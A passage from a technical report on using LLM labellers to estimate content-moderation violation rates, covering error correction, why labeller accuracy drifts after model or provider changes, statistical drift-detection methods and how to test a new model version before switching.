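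### Whether to publish the corrected figure

Pinterest publishes its main prevalence series internally without a correction and keeps checking the labeller's error rates against expert labels. Dobi and colleagues switch on the Rogan–Gladen correction in either of two situations:

- The estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.
- The difference between LLM and human results approaches the smallest change that the metric is meant to detect.

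The labeller in the 0.1% example is far over the first threshold, because its false positive rate is more than half the measured rate. At a prevalence of 0.5% and a sensitivity of 90%, the threshold is a false positive rate of about 0.05%, where false alarms and misses cancel. A labeller with fewer false alarms would understate prevalence, but by no more than 10%. The rule is less safe for a labeller with 50% sensitivity, which could understate prevalence by almost half without reaching the threshold. The comparison with human results should then reveal the problem.

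Correcting a small, steady error can replace it with a random one of similar size, which is a good statistical reason to leave it alone. Suppose prevalence is 0.5%, sensitivity is 90% and the false positive rate is 0.02%. The uncorrected figure is 0.47%, which is 0.03 points too low. With 3,000 clean and 300 violating expert labels, correcting it would add a standard error of about 0.03 points.

A steady error also distorts a trend less than a varying one. If a platform re-estimates the false positive rate every month, chance differences between the expert samples will make the corrected prevalence fluctuate. In the earlier example, finding four errors instead of three in 3,000 clean items would lower the corrected prevalence from 0.10% to 0.06%, which staff could easily mistake for a real improvement.

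The case for leaving the series uncorrected depends on the error rates staying constant, and they may change for reasons the next section covers. The case is also weaker when people use the figure for more than whether the rate is rising or falling. An uncorrected series makes real improvements look smaller when most flags are false alarms, and it can't support comparisons between policies or platforms whose labellers have different error rates. A platform could publish the uncorrected series for trends and add a corrected estimate with its uncertainty interval each quarter, when it has collected enough expert labels. If Pinterest's experts confirm that labelling errors caused an unusual movement, the company re-estimates the error rates, applies the correction and recalculates the affected days.

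## Why can a labeller's accuracy change without warning?

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the labeller from the previous section, with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate, flags 0.19% of all posts. If its false positive rate rises to 0.2%, it flags 0.29%, and the published rate goes up by 53% even though what users post hasn't changed. With an unchanged labeller, true prevalence would have to more than double, from 0.1% to 0.21%, to produce the same increase. A drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would have a much smaller effect, lowering the published rate by only 5%.

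A decision or a fault at the company that runs an LLM can slightly change the model's behaviour, for example by adding one false alarm per 1,000 harmless posts, and the platform may never hear about it. Accuracy can also change because the posts change while the model stays the same.

### When the model changes

Many platforms send requests to another company's LLM through an API. Each request names either a pinned version (a dated snapshot that should stay the same) or an alias, which the provider can redirect to a newer model. Google, for example, documents an alias that "always points to the latest stable model". After a redirection, a different model answers the platform's requests, even though the prompt and model name have not changed.

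*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how nine providers disclose changes to their models. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine providers offered versioned names, but only two published a central list of the snapshots behind their aliases. Eight kept public release notes, which covered launches and prices much better than changes to existing models. Only two providers flagged changes relevant to safety.

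A pinned version avoids redirection until the provider retires it. The platform then has to switch models by a date it did not choose. It usually knows the date in advance, but not how the new model will label its posts. The retirement date can also depend on the host. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it for another 143 days. Groq, another hosting company, automatically sends requests for older versions of Meta's Llama to newer ones, so a retired model's name can keep working but run a different model.

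A newer model has often had new safety training, which teaches it what to refuse and how to handle sensitive subjects. It may draw the line between harmful and harmless text in a different place, or refuse to process some posts at all. If the platform's software counts refusals as flags, a model that starts refusing one harmless post in 1,000 causes exactly the 53% rise in the opening example. If the software counts refusals as "not violating", the platform misses every violating post that the model refuses to process.

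A prompt can also become less suitable when the model changes. Engineers usually tune a prompt by trial and error on one LLM, so it corrects for that LLM's habits. Suppose the old model kept flagging news reports about violence, and the engineers added a firm warning against this. A new model without that habit might apply the warning too broadly and pass real threats that mention the news. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that choices such as the prompt's wording and the model could shift LLM annotations of business texts by 12 to 85 percentage points.

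### When the model stays the same

Pinning a version fixes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. But the label depends on the software around those weights too, including any system prompt (the provider's standing instructions), content filters and default settings.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two such changes in its coding product in 2026. In March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. In April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm from that line, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models. Neither change affected the API, so a labeller that called the API directly would have stayed the same, but one built on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, might have changed.

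A platform can protect itself from new defaults by specifying every setting in its requests. It has less control over filters, such as the default filter in Microsoft's cloud service that blocked posts in the Bluesky test. OpenAI's own API doesn't have that filter.

Serving software, which runs the model on the provider's hardware, can also alter labels. An LLM calculates a probability for each possible next token, which depends slightly on how the hardware rounds numbers. Providers sometimes store the weights at lower precision to save memory and money, and this changes the rounding. Even without a deliberate change, identical requests can get slightly different probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that servers process requests in batches, where the other requests affect the calculation, and that successive requests may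 reach different processors.

These differences matter most for borderline posts. A shift of two points is enough to reverse the most likely label if the model gives "violating" a probability of 51%, but not if it gives 99%. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) searches for borderline inputs because even tiny changes to a model can dramatically alter its answers to them.

Faults in serving software can be more serious. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One arose from rounding differences between 16-bit and 32-bit calculations. Parts of the system could disagree about which token was most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Anthropic had worked around the problem in 2024. When it replaced the workaround with a proper fix, it exposed a second bug, in a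 shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A labeller that answers with one word can't correct itself in later text, so if the most probable token is dropped, it may give the opposite label.

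Another bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. On Amazon's cloud service the share peaked at 0.18%, so two platforms using the same model through different hosts would have had very different exposure. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic says it doesn't change a model's weights without changing the version number. Opus 4.1's responses were nevertheless degraded for 56.5 hours, long enough to affect four daily figures in a prevalence series.

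### When the posts change

A labeller's sensitivity is an average over kinds of violation. Suppose it catches 95% of plain offers to sell prescription pills but only 50% of offers that use code words. If a tenth of the sellers' posts use code words, its overall sensitivity is 90.5%. If the sellers learn what gets their posts removed and start using code words in 40% of them, sensitivity falls to 77%, even though the labeller would still give every old post the same label.

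The false positive rate can change in the same way. During a war, many more people post news footage and angry but permitted comments, and a labeller that often mistakes these for violations will produce more false positives. After the news fades, the rate may return to its old level even though nobody has fixed the labeller.

There is little public evidence on how large this effect is. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveys 49 relevant sources and lists concept drift as one of three particularly underdeveloped topics. Concept drift is a broader term that also includes changes in content. Only one of the 18 sources on fraud and investigation focused on drift. Gabani adds that companies find such work hard to publish without revealing details that abusers could exploit.

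### What a pinned version prevents

| Cause | Does a pinned version prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The provider redirects an alias | Yes |
| The provider retires the model | No, the change comes on the retirement date |
| New safety training changes the weights | Yes, until retirement |
| The prompt no longer suits the model | Yes, until the platform switches models |
| The provider changes a default setting | No, but the platform can often specify the setting |
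| The provider changes a system prompt or filter | No |
| Serving software or numerical precision changes | No |
| Content drift | No |

Dobi and colleagues use pinned model versions "when possible" and keep validating the labeller. Pinning requires trusting the provider. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider verify that the model behind the API is the one in its published safety evaluation. The hosting company Replicate came closest. It identifies each deployment by a hash, a code computed from the deployment's contents, so a customer can later confirm that nothing in it has changed.

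A platform can go further by downloading a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard and running it on its own machines. It then controls the weights, the software and the numerical precision, and decides when to retire the model. Content drift remains, and the platform has to find its own serving bugs.

### The GPT-3.5 toxicity study

The fullest public test of how model updates affect a labeller used models that are now obsolete. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) used five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023, to label texts as toxic or non-toxic. The texts were 1,000 news comments from Civil Comments, of which 41 were toxic, and 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, of which 74 were toxic.

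The researchers wrote four prompts. The first put a short instruction before the text, and the second put the same instruction after it. The third described toxicity in detail, and the fourth added two labelled examples to the short instruction. The table gives the accuracy on Civil Comments.

| Model, oldest first | Short instruction | Instruction last | Detailed | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
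| text-davinci-002 | 80.3% | 58.7% | 86.1% | 82.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | 86.2% | 81.4% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 76.7% | 74.3% | 91.5% | 73.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 67.1% | 74.5% | 92.8% | 77.4% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 68.8% | 51.8% | 73.3% | 82.0% |

Ma and colleagues counted every move from an older model to a newer one as a possible update. This gave ten updates and, with four prompts and two datasets, 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of them, and in 70.2% of those cases it fell by more than 5%. Some of the ten updates skip intermediate models, so a platform that adopted every release would not have made them. Between consecutive releases, accuracy fell in half of the comparisons (16 of 32).

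The same model update could raise accuracy with one prompt and lower it with another. Anyone using the alias gpt-3.5-turbo moved from the March 2023 version (0301) to the June version (0613) without changing anything. On Civil Comments, accuracy with the short instruction fell by 9.6 percentage points. Ma and colleagues report a 5.1% gain for the prompt with examples, although the accuracies in their table differ by 4.1 points. The detailed prompt was the most accurate on Civil Comments for the first four models, but on the fifth it was 8.7 points less accurate than the prompt with examples.

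The effect also depended on the texts. Updating from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on the news comments in Civil Comments by an average of 11.8 points and lowered it on GitHub discussions by 16.8. Ma and colleagues suspect that a new training method caused these changes. A platform that tested the update only on news comments would have missed the drop on GitHub discussions.

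Individual predictions change more than the averages show. Across all updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. Even in cases where overall accuracy improved, at least one correct prediction became wrong 87.9% of the time.

Replacing the model can reverse labels that looked secure, whereas small rounding differences may flip only close calls. Ma and colleagues ran each text 20 times with some randomness switched on, to measure how consistently a model answered. In 63.8% of the regressions, the old model had given the same answer every time.

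### Level accuracy, different errors

Updates often shift how readily a model flags posts. A model that flags more readily catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. Overall accuracy can stay the same despite this change, because the gain on violating posts can cancel the loss on harmless ones.

Suppose a gold set contains 500 violating and 500 harmless items.

| | Old model | New model |
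|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 400 (80%) | 440 (88%) |
| Harmless items wrongly flagged | 25 (5%) | 65 (13%) |
| Correct labels | 875 | 875 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The two models would give very different statistics on the platform. If the live false positive rate rose in the same proportion, from 0.1% to 0.26%, the measured rate would rise from 0.18% to 0.35% at a prevalence of 0.1%.

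Conversely, accuracy on live posts can stay level when sensitivity falls sharply. At the same prevalence, a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 40% would be offset by a fall of just 0.05 percentage points in the false positive rate.

The regressions in the toxicity study included both missed toxic discussions and false positives. On GitHub, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set, so the newer models had mostly lost sensitivity. Severe cases were overrepresented among these losses, making up 54.1% of the toxic discussions but 66.7% of the regressions on them.

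When the detailed prompt's accuracy on Civil Comments fell from 92.8% to 73.3%, most of the additional errors must have been false positives. The number of errors rose by 195, but the sample had only 41 toxic comments, so at least 154 of the additional errors were harmless comments that the new model flagged. The false positive rate therefore rose by at least 16 percentage points.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

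Current models still differ enough that an update can change a labeller's accuracy. On one of Pinterest's gold sets, the sensitivity of recent models varied by up to 18 points. There is also newer evidence of changes that providers did not announce.

Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 API endpoints, each being one model at one provider, and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. Each host chooses its own software and precision, so these models may be less stable than users might expect.

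OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes. At the average rate, they would have had about six, so this is unlikely to be luck. Microsoft's Azure had two changes across four endpoints, including one on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius, two of the hosts, declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. The method can't show whether a change would alter any moderation labels. One of the 37 changes was probably only a superficial change in how the host's software converted tokens to text.

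Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) studied behaviour closer to moderation in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They repeatedly asked LLMs to reproduce the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages, using the same version of each page every time, and counted refusals. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and the newer GPT-5 refused 1.2%, a reduction that OpenAI had announced.

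Other changes were unannounced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's rate for pages on abortion rose from 0% to 20%. OpenAI's dedicated moderation classifier, by contrast, stayed constant between public updates.

Those percentages come from very few pages, with at most four more refusals for Israel and two for abortion. Some of the change could also be chance, because Dai and colleagues asked about each page only once per round. When they repeated one abortion-related request 100 times, GPT-4.1 refused it 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. They conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase.

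Chauvin and colleagues were also monitoring GPT-4.1 in August 2025 and saw no change. New weights would probably have changed the model's response even to a single-letter prompt. Their test could have missed a filter that reacts only to certain subjects, or a change too small to cross their deliberately high threshold. If a filter caused the change, pinning the model version would not have prevented it.

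Sometimes an API doesn't serve the model it names. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers that offer models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They compared each endpoint's answers with the official model's characteristic patterns, or fingerprint. Eleven endpoints failed this comparison, and another three deviated substantially. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers.

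A failed fingerprint test is strong evidence of a different model but not proof, and the results cover only three of the 17 resellers identified. A large platform would presumably buy from the provider or an authorised host, but researchers often don't. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 187 academic papers that used such resellers, so some published error rates may come from a different model than the one the paper names.

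## How can drift be detected and its cause identified?

When a published violation rate jumps, the figure alone can't show whether users are posting more violations, the labeller has changed, or users have started posting harmless material that the labeller mistakes for violations. The platform can find out by holding one thing constant at a time:

- It can rerun the labeller on frozen items. The posts and their expert labels are the same as before, so new answers point to a change in the labeller.
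- Experts can label fresh items. If the labeller gives its old answers on the frozen items but makes more mistakes on the fresh ones, the content has probably changed.
- Experts can relabel old items without seeing their earlier decisions. If they now decide differently, the experts or the policy have changed.

| Cause | Share of live posts flagged | Labeller's answers on frozen items | Error rates on fresh items | Experts' new labels on old items |
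|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller drift | Usually changes | Change | Usually change | Same |
| Content drift | Usually changes | Same | Change | Same |
| More violations of familiar kinds | Rises | Same | Same | Same |
| Experts apply the policy differently | Same | Same | Appear to change | Change |
| Fault that affects only live posts | Usually changes | Same | Change | Same |

The error rates are sensitivity and the false positive rate, not precision, because precision changes with prevalence. Rates can count as the same despite some random variation, which the platform can measure beforehand by running an unchanged labeller several times.

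Content drift and a fault that affects only live posts produce the same pattern. For example, a software error might cut off captions before live posts reach the labeller, while gold items bypass the faulty step. Sending some fresh posts through the gold items' route would reveal the error, because the labeller would see the full captions.

Two causes can also occur together. If the old version of the labeller is still available, the platform can run both versions on posts from both periods. Suppose the March version catches 90% of violations in March's posts and 82% in June's, while the June version catches 85% and 74%. Sensitivity has fallen by 16 percentage points, of which the new version accounts for 5 to 8 and the new content for 8 to 11, depending on which comparison the platform uses.

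### Pinterest's two tracks

Pinterest scores its LLM labeller on both new and frozen gold items, as Tian and colleagues describe. To check for content drift, it tests the labeller on the items added in each new release of the gold set. A significant drop in its score triggers an investigation and possibly a new prompt.

To check the system's stability, Pinterest periodically reruns the same LLM and prompt on the gold version used to set the baseline for the current policy. Because the items and configuration stay the same, a significant change in the results points to a technical cause, such as a bug, an unintended change in other software or randomness in the system that runs the model. The check would also reveal an unannounced change by the model's provider.

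In the content-drift track, the labeller may score lower on new gold items even if live content hasn't changed, because Pinterest deliberately chooses items unlike most of the existing set. Comparing each new batch with earlier batches chosen in the same way would be fairer. Tian and colleagues don't say how large a drop counts as significant, or whether either track has ever caught a problem.

Pinterest also watches the prevalence series itself. According to Dobi and colleagues, the system alerts an on-call owner when the weekly figure moves by more than the smallest change the metric can reliably detect. Pinterest then reruns the labeller on the same sampled posts and sends experts the flagged posts that most influence the estimate. It treats a sudden rise as suspect until these checks are done, because labelling errors tend to push the figure up when violations are rare.

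Rerunning the labeller on posts from the day of the alert can miss labeller drift. If the labeller changed on Monday and the alert came on Tuesday, the changed labeller produced the original labels for Tuesday's posts and will also produce the new ones. Rerunning a stored sample from before the rise avoids this, because its stored labels came from the old labeller.

### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

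A platform that reruns its gold set daily has to decide each time whether the latest difference is due to more than chance. A common tool is the z-test, which divides the difference by its standard error. At the 5% level, it raises an alarm if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

If nothing has changed, a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the probability of at least one false alarm in n independent tests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This probability is 40% after 10 tests and 93% after a year of weekly tests.

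Tests on a rolling window share most of their data, so false alarms still accumulate, but more slowly than they would across independent tests. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated a z-test after every new observation on streams of scores in which nothing changed. With up to 240 tests per stream, 75% of the streams produced a false alarm.

One remedy is to make each test stricter. Running 52 weekly tests at a level of about 0.1% each keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 5%. But the alarm threshold then rises from 1.96 to 3.3 standard errors, and detecting the same change with 80% power takes more than twice as many items.

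### Li's anchor method

Li proposes a test that a team can check as often as it likes without raising the risk of a false alarm above a fixed limit. It concerns companies that use one LLM, the judge, to score the output of an AI product. If the scores fall, either the product (the "system") has got worse or the judge has changed. The method works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside items with human labels, called anchors. Li mainly used 200.
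2. The current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, for example after every five live items.
3. The company subtracts the human score from the judge's score. The average gap for the original judge is the baseline, so the judge doesn't have to agree with people at the start.
4. A program bets imaginary money that the gap has moved. It starts with a wealth of 1 for each scored quality and each direction of change, and sets the size of each bet using only earlier gaps. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets gain nothing on average.
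5. The program raises an alarm if any of these wealths reaches a threshold. With five qualities, two directions and a 10% limit on false alarms, the threshold is 100.
6. A separate monitor watches the scores of live items. If it raises an alarm, the company waits for a guard window of, say, 300 items. If the anchors have also raised an alarm by the end of the window, the verdict is that the judge changed. Otherwise the verdict is that the system got worse.

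The threshold limits false alarms because a wealth that starts at 1 and changes only through fair bets has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, however long the betting lasts. With ten wealths, the chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 10%.

A similar bet would work for yes-or-no labels. Suppose a labeller normally flags 5% of the harmless items in a gold set. The program multiplies its wealth by 2.9 whenever the labeller flags a harmless item and by 0.9 whenever it doesn't. At the normal rate, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so an alarm threshold of 20 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. If the labeller flags 15% of harmless items from the start, the wealth reaches 20 after an average of about 50 items.

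For content labels, harmless and violating anchors need separate bets. A false alarm makes the gap +1 and a miss makes it −1, so a labeller could start making more of both errors without changing the average gap.

### How well the method worked

Li simulated a version change by replacing Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. This moved the average scores by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. On one dataset, the anchors detected the change in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 live items, or about 100 anchor checks. On a second dataset, they detected it in 50 of 60 runs.

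That test is weak evidence that the method can find the right cause. The new judge was more lenient, and the live monitor reacted only to falling scores, so this change couldn't lead the method to attribute the drift to the system. Li therefore also told the original judge to score more strictly. With a guard window of 300 items, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and to the system in the other 10. With a window of 50 items, it wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 runs. A longer window gives the anchors more time to trigger an alarm, but delays the verdict when the system is at fault.

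In half of those 120 runs, the product had also got worse. Li still counts "judge" as the right verdict, on the grounds that scores from a changed judge can't be trusted. The company therefore has to check its product again after fixing the judge.

The table compares three ways of testing the same anchor scores. The classical Page–Hinkley test adds up deviations from the baseline and raises an alarm when the total grows too large.

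| Method | False alarms on drift-free streams | Version change detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's betting method | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Repeated z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley test | 8% | 8% | 65% |

The z-test missed a change only when it had already raised an alarm before the change. Early alarms are probably also why the betting method scores 97% here and not 100%, since two of its 60 alarms would have come before the change.

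These experiments used human ratings of chatbot answers and summaries rather than labels for policy violations. Quality scores vary on nearly every item, whereas most posts are plainly harmless and give a monitor little evidence of drift. The limit on false alarms should still hold for content labelling, but the detection rates may differ.

Even the limit on false alarms depends on an accurate baseline. Li reused stored scores for the unchanged judge, so they matched the baseline exactly. A live labeller varies slightly between runs, so a baseline from a single run will be a little off. A monitor that runs indefinitely could eventually flag that small error as drift. Averaging several runs at the start or ignoring changes too small to matter would reduce the risk.

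In content moderation, a "system" verdict would mean that the posts had changed. Fresh expert labels would still be needed to tell whether users were posting more violations or the labeller was making more mistakes on new material.

### Simpler monitors

The simplest way to monitor for drift is to track the share of items flagged, but on live posts this can't separate the causes of a change. Netflix has the same problem with a signal it uses for an LLM that checks short texts explaining its recommendations. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) treats a lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign that the text generator has got worse. But a stricter checker would cause the same fall.

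On frozen items, a change in the share flagged points to the labeller. It can also reveal drift that kappa misses. In the earlier example of two models with equal accuracy on 1,000 gold items, kappa is 0.75 for both, but the old model flags 42.5% of the items and the new one flags 50.5%. Conversely, if a new model catches 20 fewer violations and flags 20 more harmless items, kappa falls by 0.08 while the share flagged stays the same.

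Comparing the labels item by item catches both kinds of change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying LLM systems safely, defines drift as the share of requests on which two successive versions choose different outcomes. Some of those differences may be improvements, so someone has to inspect them. The measure also misses changes that leave the outcome the same, such as flagging the same post under a different rule.

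This comparison can be very sensitive. In Li's data, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same score on only 63% to 84% of items, depending on the quality being scored, even though the average scores barely changed.

Item-by-item comparison needs no expert labels at first, so a platform can use a much larger frozen set. Suppose it stores 100,000 live posts, 0.1% of which violate policy, and the labeller flags 190 of them. If the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, a rerun would flag about 290. Experts would then need to review only the 100 or so posts whose labels changed. A gold set with 400 harmless items of similar difficulty would usually show no change.

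A platform can also run a second model alongside its labeller on live posts. More disagreement between them could mean that either model has changed or that one of them is making mistakes on new content. If both make the same mistakes, disagreement won't rise. A second model is therefore most useful for deciding which posts experts should review.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a second model's labels with a few human ones. In a question-answering test, this method kept false alarms below its 15% target throughout, despite repeated checks. But a new kind of content may have to become common before a monitor detects it. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a monitor for the safety model Llama Guard 3 detected all ten simulated attack campaigns, but typically only once the attacks made up 11.5% of traffic,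 which may be a hundred times the share of violations on a platform.

Fingerprint tests check for changes in the model itself. The method that Chauvin and colleagues used to monitor API endpoints can detect a single step of additional training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* aims to detect changes cheaply when users can see only the model's text output. Such tests can't show whether moderation labels have changed, but a platform could rerun its gold set whenever a test detects a change in the model.

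### Are the published thresholds based on measurements?

Camuffo and colleagues give the most specific thresholds. They recommend rerunning a frozen "audit set" whenever the model or its settings change, and comparing kappa before and after. A change below 0.05 is acceptable, one between 0.05 and 0.10 needs investigation, and a larger one rules out switching to the new model or settings. They say 30 to 50 items are enough to detect a change of 0.05 for simple labels, although their default is 100.

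That minimum is too small. On 50 items, half of them violating, one extra error lowers kappa by 0.04, so two extra errors trigger an investigation and three stop the switch. Suppose four of the items are so borderline that the labeller is equally likely to give either answer. Two runs of an unchanged labeller would then differ by enough to trigger at least an investigation 29% of the time.

The paper also includes template logs as examples. In one, kappa falls from 0.68 to 0.52 after a change of model, and the team switches back to the previous model. The logs aren't evidence that the thresholds work, because none of the experiments that Camuffo and colleagues list is a drift audit.

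Imran and Zaman (2026) make a similar proposal for software engineering research in *OLAF*. They would keep 50 to 100 items on which at least two experts substantially agree, and measure drift by changes in kappa and in the mix of labels. They set no alarm threshold and leave testing to future work.

Both proposals call for a rerun after a known change, which would miss changes that a provider doesn't announce. Camuffo and colleagues add periodic checks for long studies, for example every quarter. But quarterly checks would probably have missed the fault that degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

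Each week at Netflix, at least three people rate about 300 explanations, and their majority vote becomes the reference. The LLM's score must be no more than two standard deviations below the average individual rater's. Kong and colleagues apply this rule to the whole sample and separately to newly added titles, where they expect content drift to appear first.

If three raters score 95%, 90% and 85%, the LLM must score at least 80%. If the next week's explanations are harder and the raters score 98%, 90% and 76%, it needs only 66%. The rule avoids blaming the LLM for items that people also find difficult. But when raters are inconsistent, the LLM's accuracy could fall a long way without triggering an alarm. The rule raised no alarms during a five-week trial, so there is no evidence yet of how well it detects real drift.

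The weekly reviews found problems that the agreement scores missed. Some explanations met every requirement but were confusing, and others compared stand-up specials from very different cultural contexts. Experts who check a content labeller should therefore also read its mistakes and look for patterns.

### What frozen items miss

A frozen set can miss small shifts if it is small or rarely used. When Li used 50 anchors and rescored one after every 20 live items, the method detected the version change in only 4 of 60 runs. With 150 anchors and one rescored after every eight items, it detected the change in 37 runs. The pattern was the same in the second dataset.

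A change that affects one subject is also hard to see in an overall score. If 10 of 500 gold items are about abortion and the labeller starts wrongly flagging a fifth of such posts, only two labels change. Li's method has this weakness too, because it combines anchors from all topics. Separate monitors for each topic would need more anchors and a higher alarm threshold to limit false alarms.

Frozen items also become outdated. If a gold set predates pill sellers' new code words, the labeller can keep its old score on that set even if it misses those words in current posts. Experts' understanding of the policy can also change, so Li recommends relabelling anchors periodically. When a platform replaces old items, it should run the labeller on the old and new sets on the same day. Otherwise it can't tell whether a lower score comes from harder items or a worse labeller.

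Finally, a labeller can improve on frozen items without improving on live posts if the items leak into its training data. A provider might train a new model on public posts and the moderation decisions about them. Engineers can cause a similar problem by tuning a prompt on the gold set. Netflix adds its weekly ratings to its tuning data, so those items can't serve as an independent check afterwards. *Regime-Conditional Verification* avoids this by auditing only items that weren't used to train or calibrate the system.

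A platform can withhold some gold items from its engineers and compare the labeller's scores on the withheld items with its scores on the rest. A much higher score on the items the engineers have used suggests that they tuned the prompt too closely to those items. This comparison won't detect leaks through the provider if the platform sends both sets to the same API. To detect those leaks, the platform needs newly posted items of similar difficulty that experts have just labelled.

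## How should a new model version be tested before it replaces the old one?

A planned switch is easier to check than drift because the platform knows about it in advance and can usually run both versions for a while. The platform can give both the same expert-labelled items and look at where their answers differ.

### Comparing two versions on the same items

Suppose a gold set contains 400 violating items. The old version catches 360 of them and the new version 340.

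| | New version flags | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version flags** | 328 | 32 |
| **Old version misses** | 12 | 28 |

Sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 85%. The 328 items that both versions caught and the 28 that both missed carry no information about which version is better, a point that *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes about comparisons of video models. Only the other 44 matter. If the versions were equally good, each of the 44 would be as likely to favour one version as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, calculates how often coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 32 to 12:

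χ² = (32 − 12)² / (32 + 12) = 9.1

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 95% interval for the fall in sensitivity is 1.8 to 8.2 points. If the platform had tested the versions on two separate samples of 400 items and found the same two sensitivities, the p-value would have been about 0.03. The same test works for false positives when it is run on clean items.

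Some of the 44 differences may be random, and running the old version twice shows roughly how many. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested three LLM judges and found that the share of answers that changed was 12 to 35 percentage points higher after switching versions than after rerunning the same version.

### How many items the test needs

The number of items depends on the change the platform wants to detect, Δ, and the share of items on which the versions differ, d. For 80% power, it is about

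n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − Δ²) / Δ²

With d = 11% and Δ = 5 points, this gives 340 violating items. Separate samples would take 680 each, as calculated earlier, or 1,360 expert labels in total.

The saving depends on how often the versions make the same mistakes. With sensitivities of 90% and 85%, the share of positive items on which the versions disagree (d) must be at least 5%. If their mistakes were unrelated, d would be 22%, which *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* treats as the upper limit.

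| Share of violating items on which the versions differ | Items needed to detect a fall from 90% to 85% |
|---|---|
| 5% (the new version only loses items) | 150 |
| 11% | 340 |
| 22% (unrelated mistakes) | 680 |

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared five LLMs with one another on four public tests. Pairing reduced the number of items needed by a factor of 1.3 to 5.4, with a median of 2.15. Kotawala also warns against the common mistake of simply multiplying the output of a standard formula or tool by one minus the correlation between the models. For three of five standard formulas and tools, this gives half the correct number of items. In the example here, this mistake would give about 170 items, and the test would miss the fall half the time.

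A platform won't know d before the test, but it can estimate it by running both versions on a gold set it already has. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes a similar option for clinical researchers, who can check the share of differing results partway through a trial and adjust the sample size.

If the old and new versions label 11% of items differently, a test on the 50 to 100 items that Imran and Zaman recommend can reliably detect a change in accuracy only if it is at least about 9 to 13 percentage points.

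### Setting acceptance margins in advance

A new version can be worth adopting without being better, for example if it is cheaper or the old one is about to be withdrawn. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) notes that the aim in such cases is often to show that the new model is not meaningfully worse.

That requires an acceptance margin, the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) stresses that researchers should fix the margin before they see the data. The new version passes only if the worst plausible change is within the margin. The table applies a margin of 4 points to three possible results, using a one-sided 95% limit as the worst plausible change.

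| Violating items | Lost | Gained | Change in sensitivity | p-value | Worst plausible change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 32 | 12 | −5.0 points | 0.003 | −7.7 points | Fails |
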